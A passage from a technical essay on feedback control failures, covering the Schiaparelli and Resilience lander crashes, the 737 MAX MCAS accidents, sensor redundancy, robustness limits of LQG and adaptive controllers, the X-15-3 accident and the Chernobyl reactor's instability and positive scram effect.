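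The engineers believed that the flag would stay up for 15 milliseconds. At 200 degrees per second, for example, that would have caused an error of about 3 degrees. The flag stayed up much longer, and the error reached about 165 degrees. According to the software's estimate, the lander was almost upside down. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the project accepted the sensor, or tested the sensor's behaviour in saturation after delivery.

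Fifteen seconds after the heat shield separated, the radar began measuring the distance to the ground. The software converted that distance into an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so in a simplified version of the calculation, a radar distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

The software detected that its two sources of altitude disagreed, but its designers had considered only a radar fault as the cause. They had also decided that the software should use the radar after five seconds regardless, because the lander could not land without it. The software combined an accurate distance with a wrong tilt estimate and calculated a negative altitude, which simultaneously satisfied the rules for releasing the parachute and stopping the thrusters. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation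 completed*, the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30.

Several simple checks could have caught the error. An altitude above the surface of Mars can't be negative, and it can't fall by several kilometres in a second. A lander pointing its radar at the sky would not receive echoes from the ground. The board recommended checks of this kind, backup modes for landing with degraded information, and tests of the worst cases the designers could think of. It also suggested ignoring the rotation sensor while the parachute opens.

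The board thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and that probably nobody would then have found the other weaknesses. That success would have been misleading evidence about the design.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and a powerful function

The 737 MAX has a vane on each side of the nose that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushes the nose down when this angle is too high. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the vanes.

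On 29 October 2018, the left vane of Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the error to a repair shop that had miscalibrated the vane, which mechanics had fitted the day before the flight. A stall warning started as the aircraft left the runway at Jakarta. Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail. The captain countered it more than 20 times. After the first officer took over, the corrections became too small, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

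Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and completed the flight, but their maintenance report left out some of what had happened.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left vane jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. This crew also switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while American investigators thought a bird had probably struck the vane.

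An earlier version of MCAS had been better protected against a bad vane. It acted only if the vane measured a high angle and a separate sensor measured a strong upward acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing then extended the function to slower flight, where the acceleration would be normal, so it dropped the acceleration condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again each time the pilots stopped correcting it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and stop an unwanted activation, but its tests did not reproduce the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a faulty vane would cause at the same time.

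An alert for disagreement between the vanes was meant to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and left the fix for a later update.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the US Federal Aviation Administration cleared a revised design in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and pilots train for these failures in a simulator.

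### Resilience: the reading came 2 kilometres late

The lunar lander Resilience, built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on 6 June 2025. Its laser rangefinder should have started giving valid distances to the ground by an altitude of 3 kilometres. According to ispace's *Mission 2 “SMBC x HAKUTO-R VENTURE MOON” 技術要因分析の報告会* (2025), the first valid reading came at 893 metres, about 36 seconds after the lander passed 3 kilometres.

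The lander then braked hard, but it was going too fast. At about 650 metres it was descending at 66 metres per second instead of the planned 44. Stopping in the remaining distance would have required a steady deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, compared with 1.5 at the planned speed. The lander averaged about 2.8 until its last transmission, at 192 metres, when it was still falling at 42 metres per second. Stopping from there would have required 4.6. It hit the ground about five seconds later, at an estimated 14 to 20 metres per second.

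The sensor gave valid distances for the last 16 seconds, but by then the lander had left the recoverable region, and its actuators could no longer save it.

ispace had tested the rangefinder before the flight, but never under landing conditions. The manufacturer's specification gave a range of 14 kilometres. In ispace's outdoor tests, with a stationary instrument and a target about as reflective as the expected landing site, the range was about 7.5 kilometres. The engineers cut this by 60 per cent to allow for the lander's speed, which left exactly the 3 kilometres they needed. They had considered measuring the effect of speed from an aircraft but could not find a workable plan. Their fastest test was at 55 metres per second over 1.5 kilometres, whereas the descent would involve speeds of 70 to 200 metres per second at 3 to 10 kilometres.

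They had also tested darker targets, and found a stationary range of only 3.0 to 4.5 kilometres. The same 60 per cent cut would reduce that to 1.2 to 1.8 kilometres, much closer to what happened on the Moon. Two unfavourable conditions, each already considered separately, would therefore have been enough together to use up the margin. This does not show that dark ground caused the failure, because ispace could not rule out several other explanations, including radiation damage to the instrument and a larger effect of speed than expected.

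Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing* reported that the rangefinder was a model new to space, used because the supplier of the previous model had stopped making it. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists seven recommendations from an external task force, including more resources for testing, better supplier selection and better fault detection during flight. The task force also recommended terrain-relative navigation, in which the lander compares sensor readings of the terrain with a map. ispace plans to launch its next lander in 2028, and the design passed its preliminary review in November 2026, according to sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026).

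### Redundancy and voting

Engineers usually protect against a faulty sensor by installing more than one. If there are two and their readings disagree, the computer can detect a fault but cannot determine which sensor is wrong. If there are three, it can take the middle value or follow the majority, which engineers call *voting*, so one faulty sensor has little effect.

The benefit of using three sensors depends on their failing independently. Suppose each sensor has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, two or more of the three will fail on about 3 flights in a million. But suppose 5 per cent of failures have a cause that affects all three sensors at once, such as ice or a design mistake. These shared failures happen on 50 flights in a million, and adding two more identical sensors would not prevent them, even though it would eliminate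 almost all of the cases where sensors fail together by chance.

Sensors of the same design share any error in it, so they may agree with each other and all be wrong. Resilience carried two laser rangefinders, and both gave the same readings. ispace used this agreement as evidence against contamination or launch damage, which would be unlikely to affect both instruments equally. On Schiaparelli, lack of money had led the project to replace redundant electronics with a single set. But a second rotation sensor of the same type, with the same flag setting, would have gone off the scale during the same swing. (The same doubt applies when one AI model monitors another that was trained in the same way.)

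Voting can even make matters worse. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same position during a climb. The computers followed the majority, and the stall protection pushed the nose down until the pilots managed to disable it.

Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together, and an aircraft or spacecraft sometimes already carries them. Schiaparelli's accelerometers were some distance from its centre of gravity, so they also registered its rotation. After the crash, investigators reconstructed the lander's swinging from the accelerometer data and found that it matched the rotation sensor's readings. The lander could in principle have made the same comparison on board.

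Using different sensors also requires a rule for choosing which reading to use, and the rule can be wrong. Schiaparelli's software kept using a bad estimate of tilt without checking it. ispace's first lander, by contrast, crashed in 2023 after its software rejected correct readings. According to the company's findings, covered in Mehta's *Moon Monday #129*, the measured distance to the ground suddenly increased when the lander crossed the rim of a crater. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The lander hovered about 5 kilometres up, as if it were about to touch down, until it ran out of fuel and fell.

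The right rule for handling conflicting sensor readings depends partly on whether the system can do without the measurement. A 737 MAX can fly safely with MCAS switched off, so two angle-of-attack vanes are enough to protect against a single false reading. If they disagree, the computer can stop using them for MCAS. A lander in its final descent can't do without an altitude reading, so it has to choose one and act on it before it runs out of fuel or distance.

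## Modelling limits: when the real system differs from the one designed for

To choose a command, a controller needs a reliable reading of the plant's current state and a model of how the plant will respond. The model may be explicit, as in an autopilot's software, or implicit in the settings an engineer chose. The difference between the model and the real plant is the *model error*, and engineers can calculate how much of it a given loop can tolerate.

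### The small-gain condition

Engineers usually know a plant's slow behaviour well but its fast behaviour, such as the flexing of a fuselage, poorly. They can include this uncertainty in the model by using a band around the nominal frequency response. At each frequency, the band's half-width is the largest relative error, e, that the engineer wants to allow for.

The bound e on the model's error, as a percentage of the response it predicts, might be 10 per cent for slow signals and several hundred per cent for fast ones. Once e passes 100 per cent, the real response may have the opposite sign from the model's, so the designer no longer knows its phase. Stein calls the range of frequencies where e stays well below 100 per cent the available bandwidth.

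The amount of error that a loop can absorb follows from its distance to −1:

1. In the model, the loop gain at some frequency is L, and its distance from −1 is |1 + L|.
2. A relative error of up to e in the plant moves the loop gain by up to e × |L|.
3. The loop gain therefore cannot reach −1 as long as e × |L| is less than |1 + L|.
4. Since T = L/(1 + L), this is the same as e × |T| < 1.

If the controller stabilises the model and the last inequality, called the *small-gain condition*, holds at every frequency, the controller also stabilises every plant in the band. This result assumes that the real plant has as many unstable poles as the model. If e × |T| reaches 1 at any frequency, some plant in the band puts the loop gain exactly at −1.

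Suppose the error is 10 per cent at low frequencies and, at higher frequencies, 4 per cent for each radian per second. The table compares a slow and a fast controller for the same plant. T begins to fall at about 10 radians per second with the slow controller and at about 40 with the fast one.

| Frequency (radians per second) | Model error e | Slow loop: \|T\| | Slow loop: e × \|T\| | Fast loop: \|T\| | Fast loop: e × \|T\| |
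|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 120% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 400% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.49 |

The slow loop is safe even though the model is off by up to 400 per cent at 100 radians per second, because the loop hardly responds at that frequency. The fast loop fails the test, which requires the loop to work for every plant in the band. It might still work on the actual plant, but the designer can't guarantee that.

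As with delay, lowering the gain can solve the problem only if the plant is stable. For an unstable plant, the peak of T is at least 1 even without delay, so the model's relative error must be below 100 per cent at some frequencies.

### Optimal for the model, fragile in practice

By the 1970s control theorists had methods for computing the best controller automatically. The engineer supplies a linear model and a quantity to minimize, the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, and the method returns the feedback gains that minimize it. If the controller can measure the plant's whole state, the resulting loop is also robust. It stays stable even if the actuator's real effect is half the modelled effect or many times larger, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

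Most controllers can measure only part of the state, and with noise, so they need an estimator, such as the Kalman filter, which combines the measurements with a copy of the model to estimate the state. Theorists had proved that combining the best estimator with the best feedback gains gives the best controller for the whole noisy problem, known as LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian), but they had not settled whether the generous margins survived. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

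Doyle proved this with one small example. The plant has two state variables, and the sensor reads only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the command, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. Both poles are unstable, at 1 per second. The controller is designed to minimise q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², added up over time, so a large q gives deviations much more weight than control effort.

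Doyle solved this problem exactly and then multiplied the actuator's real effect by a factor m, while the estimator's copy of the model kept m at 1. The loop becomes unstable as soon as m exceeds

1 + 1/(fd), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

A post that works through the example, *no gain margins lqg* (2017), contrasts it with the guaranteed margins of the version that measures the whole state. With q and σ equal, Doyle's equations give these limits:

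| q and σ | Actuator can be stronger than the model by | Actuator can be weaker by |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| 60 | 1% | 7.0% |
| 9,600 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

In the last row, an actuator 0.02 per cent stronger than specified makes the optimal loop unstable. An actuator 7 per cent too strong makes the loop unstable for every choice of q and σ in this example.

This was a surprise because both halves of the controller were optimal and the first half had good margins when used alone. Designers had also expected raising q or σ to make a loop less sensitive, but here it made the loop more sensitive. The cost function includes deviations and effort, and the noise terms represent disturbances, but nothing in the calculation represents an actuator that differs from the model. The optimisation will therefore reduce the margin by any amount if doing so lowers the cost slightly.

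Doyle added that stable plants can have the same problem, and concluded that LQG designers have to check the margins of every design, as their predecessors did. He also suggested designing the estimator for fictitious extra noise. In this example, that works well if the added noise is very large and enters at the actuator. The loop then stays stable even if the actuator is about half as strong as modelled, or more than a hundred times stronger, but the estimator is no longer optimal for the real noise.

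Stein, who like Doyle worked with Honeywell, complained more broadly that automated design tools hide the limits of feedback control from the people who use them. In his 1989 lecture, he imagined an engineer who sets a few weights at a workstation, lets the optimiser run, generates the code automatically and switches the system on without looking at the loop. Stein attributed many of the resulting "rude surprises" to excessive bandwidth. In terms of the small-gain condition, the tool has kept T large at frequencies where the model error exceeds 100 per cent. He counted the long disputes over the X-29 among the results.

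### Controllers that adjust themselves

*Adaptive control* tries to correct for a wrong model while the system is running, by changing the controller's gains in response to its errors. Around 1980 several groups proved that such controllers would stabilise a plant with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's structure, including exactly how many more poles than zeros it had. Real equipment always has some fast dynamics that the model leaves out, so this assumption is never quite true.

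Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated an adaptive controller whose design model had a slightly wrong structure. The model was a first-order plant with a stable pole at −1, but the simulated plant had two more poles, both well damped and about 15 times faster. The controller had two adjustable gains, one on the command and one on the measured output. It changed each gain at a rate proportional to the error times the signal that the gain acted on.

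The extra poles would have been harmless if the gains had been fixed. The feedback gain started at 0.65, and by the standard test for this plant, the loop stays stable up to a gain of about 17. But the adaptation raised the gain to that limit.

In one run, the command was constant and a small disturbance made the output oscillate at 8 radians per second. The oscillation appeared in both the measured output and the error, which the adaptation law multiplied together. Because an oscillation multiplied by itself is never negative, the product had a positive average, which pushed the feedback gain in the same direction for as long as the disturbance lasted. The output looked settled for minutes, apart from a small steady ripple, until the gain crossed the limit and the loop became unstable.

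Rohrs and colleagues saw this drift under a constant command with a sinusoidal disturbance at every frequency they tried, and with a constant disturbance. The time to instability varied with the inverse square of the disturbance remaining in the output. Filtering out half of the disturbance makes the loop last four times as long, but it still becomes unstable. A disturbance at 16.1 radians per second, where the real plant's lag reaches 180 degrees, was worse and made the loop unstable in little more than a minute.

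In a reply printed in the journal, Åström attributed the drift to the command. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of gains fit such a command equally well, so a disturbance can push the gains from one pair to the next. A slow sinusoidal command, if strong enough, determines both gains and stops the drift. Following Åström's rule, "don't fit a model to bad data", the controller can add test signals or stop adapting when the command isn't informative.

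Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of this argument but did not think it solved the problem. Some of the commands that made their loop unstable were informative by the usual measure, but their frequency was too high. They also warned that even with sufficiently informative commands, an adaptive loop might tolerate only a very small model error. Both sides agreed that adaptation is safe only with the right data, and a plant produces little of that data when it runs steadily, as most operators want.

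Adaptation also complicates redundancy. Stein pointed out that if several computers run the same adaptive law on separate noisy sensors, their parameters drift apart randomly. Eventually the difference exceeds any threshold for declaring a computer faulty, even though none is.

### Adaptive laws that stay bounded

Later adaptive laws restrict the drift. One stops adapting when the error is small enough for the expected disturbances to explain. Another pulls each parameter gently back towards a starting value. A third, called *projection*, sets limits for the parameters in advance and cancels any adjustment that would cross them. In the 1985 example, a limit of 10 on the feedback gain would keep it well below 17.

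The proofs for these laws depend on conditions. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a criterion for controllers that adapt slowly. Criteria of this kind require the signals in the loop to have most of their energy at frequencies where the real plant follows the design model reasonably well. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) uses projection to make an adaptive loop robust to unmodelled dynamics without restricting the plant's initial state. This result applies to linear, time-invariant plants whose states the controller can measure.

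These repairs work, and they counter the claim that adaptive control is inherently unsafe, but they still require prior knowledge. To choose a limit of 10, a designer has to know that the danger begins near 17 and not near 7, and that threshold depends on the fast dynamics the model leaves out.

### The X-15's gain changer

The best-known accident with an adaptive controller involved a design older than this theory. The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft released from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet (13.7 kilometres). It flew at up to six times the speed of sound and above 350,000 feet, so the air pressure on its control surfaces ranged from almost nothing to nearly 1,900 pounds per square foot. A gain that suits one end of that range is wrong at the other, so the third aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system called the MH-96, built by Minneapolis Honeywell.

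The MH-96's *gain changer* raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, a sign that it was near the edge of stability, and was designed to hold it there. It did this without estimating a model of the aircraft.

This worked well for most of the programme. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and concludes that the system was better than the fixed-gain version for flights out of the atmosphere. Engineers once coated one side of the horizontal tail with an experimental material that made it an inch thicker than the other, and the aircraft's handling did not change.

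But the gain changer responded to signs of oscillation, and these were not always a good guide to the margin:

- Electrical noise could look like oscillation, so the gain fell when the aircraft needed it.
- Slack in the mechanical linkages hid small oscillations. During re-entry the gain could stay at its maximum while the thickening air made the control surfaces more powerful.
- Large pilot commands saturated the electronics, which masked the oscillation. The gain then rose too far, until the surfaces were swinging at their maximum speed and the swinging sustained itself.

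On two flights the aircraft briefly lost roll control because pitch and roll used the same surfaces, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experimental wingtip probe began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required environmental tests of the probe. Malfunction lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft slowly turned to the right of its course.

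Adams seems to have misread an attitude indicator that had two modes. Ground controllers had seen signs of trouble but kept telling him that the flight looked good. Almost four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it half a minute later, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces from stop to stop at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, killing Adams.

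Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took direct control of the thrusters but apparently forgot. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. Barshi and colleagues still attribute the accident mainly to the untested probe and to the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only loss of a crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

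### Flying the accident again in simulation

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They built a detailed simulation of the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, and the adaptive gain system began to oscillate. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

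They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on later theory. It adds adaptive corrections to a schedule of fixed gains for different flight conditions. When a control surface reaches its limit, the controller calculates how much of the error the limit causes and does not adapt to that part. With the same failure, the simulated aircraft completed its mission. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), the journal version, describes the new design as combining gain scheduling with an allowance for limited surface movement.

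The simulation doesn't support the conference paper's claim that all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with the new controller. The 80 per cent failure is an assumption that reproduces many of the events, but other assumptions might too. In the real flight, the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. An automatic loop that followed the planned path replaced the pilot, so the simulation left out the misread instrument and the reassurances from the ground. The new controller allows for limits on how far the control surfaces can move, but on the X-15-3 they had also reached the limit on how fast they could move. The simulation does show that the new controller copes with a sudden large loss of control power that defeats the reconstructed old one.

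### Certifying a learned controller

Certifying a controller means showing in advance that it will keep the plant safe. For linear loops, engineers rely heavily on gain and phase margins. Dydek (2007) points out in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* that these margins do not apply while a controller is adapting, because the loop is then nonlinear. Dydek calls the lack of a substitute the chief practical obstacle to using adaptive controllers in aircraft, and computes substitute margins numerically by varying the delay, the unmodelled dynamics and the loss of control power.

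A neural network no longer changes once training ends, but it is still nonlinear. One way to certify it is to find a measure of the deviation that provably shrinks at every step. Suppose that in the model, a deviation x becomes 1.2x + u one step later, where u is the network's command. A verification program divides the range from −1 to 1 into small cells and bounds the network's output on each. If it shows that the next deviation is always at most 0.9 times the size of the current one, every path that starts in that range converges to zero.

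This proof is about the model. If the real plant's next step can differ from the model's prediction by up to 5 per cent of the current deviation, the factor is at most 0.95 and the proof still holds. At 15 per cent, the factor could be 1.05, and the certificate no longer guarantees anything. Engineers can include this error band in the calculation, but they have to choose its width, as they do for the small-gain condition.

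A second difficulty is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 cells, and a drone with twelve would need 10²⁴. Practical programs need far fewer because they divide the range finely only where they have to, but proofs of this kind have mostly covered small plants such as pendulums and simplified drones.

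The small-gain condition can show that a control loop containing a neural network is stable, however many neurons the network has. Suppose the network only adds a correction to an ordinary linear controller, and the rest of the loop returns that correction to the network's input at no more than twice its size. If the network's output is never more than 0.4 times the size of its input, a signal going round this path comes back at most 0.8 times as large, so the loop is stable, but this limit also keeps the network from doing very much.

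Some recent guarantees cover controllers that adapt during operation, such as the gain-switching controller of Shakouri and colleagues. Their 2026 theorem holds for linear plants with any number of state variables, but it requires noise-free measurements of all of them. It therefore does not cover the plant on which the adaptive controllers failed in 1985, because that plant had three state variables and the controller measured only one.

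Where no certificate covers the real plant, a second controller can take over. Rohrs and colleagues recommended using the adaptive laws of their time only with a "safety net", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable. The backup has to take over while it can still recover the plant. On the X-15-3, turning off the MH-96 depended on a pilot who was already dealing with several other failures.

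## Chernobyl: sensing, modelling and actuation failing together

A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system is a backup controller that drives neutron-absorbing rods into the core to stop the chain reaction when normal control fails. On 26 April 1986, an operator at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the shutdown button, and about ten seconds later the reactor exploded. According to David Mosey's account in Nuclear Engineering International, the explosion killed two people, and 28 more soon died of radiation poisoning. The operators could not read the quantity that mattered most, the designers had misjudged how the reactor behaved at low power, and the rods moved slowly and at first sped up the chain reaction.

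### An unstable pole that depends on power

A chain reaction is steady when each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. *Reactivity* measures how far each generation exceeds or falls short of the one before. Around half a per cent of the neutrons, a share called β, emerge late, some by many seconds. This delay normally keeps changes in power slow enough to control. If reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, faster than any machinery can respond.

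Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. They used graphite to slow neutrons, which sustains the reaction, and ordinary water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled, fewer neutrons were absorbed and reactivity rose. The *void coefficient* is the change in reactivity for a given change in the proportion of steam. In a new RBMK it was negative, because the core also held about 240 fixed absorbers. Operators removed these as the fuel burned up, leaving one in Unit 4 by April 1986, and the coefficient became strongly positive.

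A reactor with a positive void coefficient can be stable, even though steam in its core raises power. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which pushes power back down, and near full power this effect usually outweighed the effect of steam. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, explained in Nuclear Engineering International why it did not at low power. There is then so little steam in the core that one extra megawatt adds many times more steam by volume than it would at full power. That steam raises power further, which makes more steam, so the reactor has an unstable pole.

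Stein used Chernobyl as his gravest example of an unstable plant, and put its unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 per second. At that rate, power doubles every 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. The control rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, long enough for power to double 39 to 52 times. Power would rise from 200 megawatts before the accident to Stein's peak figure of 300,000 megawatts in four to five seconds. In that time the rods could travel at most 2 metres into a core 7 metres high.

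The pole was not especially fast. It corresponds to a stick about 3 metres long, which is easier to balance than a one-metre stick. The X-29's pole was at least three times faster, but the aircraft's actuators responded in about a twentieth of a second.

Stein's estimate is rough because he took it from the final power rise in a 1986 reconstruction. In later Soviet calculations, power reached 31 to 64 times its starting level 6.5 seconds after the shutdown began, doubling every 1.1 to 1.3 seconds on average. Even at that rate, power would double at least about 14 times while the rods went in.

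### The night of the test

The operators were about to shut Unit 4 down for maintenance and wanted to run a test first. If the plant lost its outside power supply, its diesel generators would need time to start, and the test was to show whether a turbine still spinning down could run the pumps in the meantime. The times below come mostly from a 1991 Soviet commission's report, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) printed in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Power is given in megawatts of heat, and full power was 3,200.

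| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators begin to reduce power |
| 14:00 | The grid controller in Kiev asks for a delay, and the reactor stays at about half power |
| 23:10 | Operators resume the reduction |
| 26 April, 00:28 | During a switch between automatic control systems, power falls from about 500 megawatts to 30 |
| About 01:00 | Operators steady the reactor at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 or more |
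| 01:03 and 01:07 | They start the last two of the eight main coolant pumps |
| 01:23:04 | They cut off steam to the turbine, and the four pumps that it powers begin to slow |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms report high power and a fast rise |
| 01:23:47 | Coolant flow drops sharply and steam pressure jumps |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm reports rising pressure around the core, a sign of a burst fuel channel, and the rod drives lose power |

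The rods stopped about halfway down.

The delay and the later drop in power let xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, build up in the core. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon as fast as it forms, but after a reduction it accumulates for hours. The operators had to withdraw more and more rods to keep the reaction going. Meanwhile, the extra pumps and the low power left the water entering the core within about 3 degrees of boiling, with almost no steam above it. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot of steam.

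### A margin that the operators could not read

The *operating reactivity margin* is the absorption provided by the rods in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods. The rules required the operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15. Engineers later calculated from stored data that it was about 8 just before the test.

The operators did not have that figure. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it from some 4,000 inputs, which took 10 to 15 minutes according to the IAEA advisory group and about five according to Dyatlov. Either is far too slow while conditions are changing. No alarm or automatic shutdown depended on the margin.

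The operators also had little information about how power was distributed in the core. At 200 megawatts they had to rely on detectors outside the core. These were all mounted at mid-height and could not distinguish a peak at the top from one at the bottom. The core was so large, and had so much xenon in the middle, that its upper and lower halves behaved almost like separate reactors. Controlling it in this state could take up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

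The operators thought the margin was there only to let them even out the power across the core. Nobody had explained to them that a low margin also made the void coefficient more positive and could cause the emergency shutdown to add reactivity.

The second effect came from the design of the rods. A 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below each absorbing section to keep water out of the channel when the operators withdrew the rod. With the rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod moved down, absorber replaced water at the top, which reduced reactivity there. But at the bottom, graphite replaced water, and reactivity rose because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. At 0.4 metres per second, the graphite took about three seconds to push out the lower column of water.

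Engineers call this the *positive scram effect*, "scram" being the usual word for an emergency shutdown. A rod that was already partly inserted had no such column of water beneath it, so the size of the effect depended on how many rods were fully out. Calculations made after the accident give the result for three margins:

| Margin (rods) | Effect of pressing the button |
|---|---|
| About 30 | A strong reduction in reactivity |
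| About 15 | A reduction of less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | An increase during the first eight seconds |

At a margin of 7, the shutdown has an inverse response, meaning that it raises the reactor's power before lowering it, and this initial effect lasts for many of the reactor's doubling times.

### What the designers knew

Engineers measured the positive scram effect in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The project's scientific managers called the effect extremely dangerous. In 1984 the chief design organisation wrote to every plant with an RBMK, saying it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 out of 211 and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core.

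The warning therefore reached the plants as organisations, but nobody changed the operating procedures or explained the danger to the control-room staff. The IAEA group reported a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposed limit would not have been enough anyway, because by the Soviet commission's reckoning it would still have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

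The designers' model of the void effect was wrong as well. They calculated that a complete loss of water would first raise reactivity by 2β and then lower it until the reactor shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave a rise of about 5β, with no shutdown. Measurements at more than half power also pointed to a large void coefficient, but nobody had calculated or measured it below half power, where the accident happened.

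There had been an earlier warning in 1975, when an RBMK near Leningrad damaged some of its fuel after running with a low margin. Dyatlov writes that a commission responded by recommending a lower void coefficient, redesigned rods and a fast emergency shutdown. The Soviet authorities made all three changes after 1986.

### From operator error to design fault

In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the cause of the accident was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. The IAEA's advisory group largely accepted this explanation in its *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Stein took his account from a seminar given that year at Brookhaven National Laboratory, so his lecture repeats several claims that the group later withdrew.

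The group's 1992 revision, usually called INSAG-7, corrected these points among others:

- No rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although there should have been one.
- The drop to 30 megawatts at 00:28 was not clearly an operator's mistake. Its cause is unknown.
- The procedures allowed the staff to block the automatic shutdown that would have followed the loss of both turbines.

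The last correction undermines part of Stein's argument. He thought an automatic shutdown would have saved the plant if the operators had been unable to switch off the safety circuits. But that shutdown would have used the same rods. According to INSAG-7, it might have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier, when the turbine stopped.

The group still faulted the operators for letting the margin fall below the limit, and for changing the test on the spot instead of stopping to think when they could not reach the planned power. It added that with nearly all the rods withdrawn, even well-designed rods would have been slow to shut the reactor down.

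### Did the shutdown start the excursion?

By one account, the slowing pumps let more of the water boil, power began to rise uncontrollably, and the shutdown came too late or made things worse. Stein gives this account, in which the automatic controller inserted all its available rods before the final rise: "too little control authority, applied too slowly." By the other account, the reactor was steady until the shutdown itself caused the power surge.

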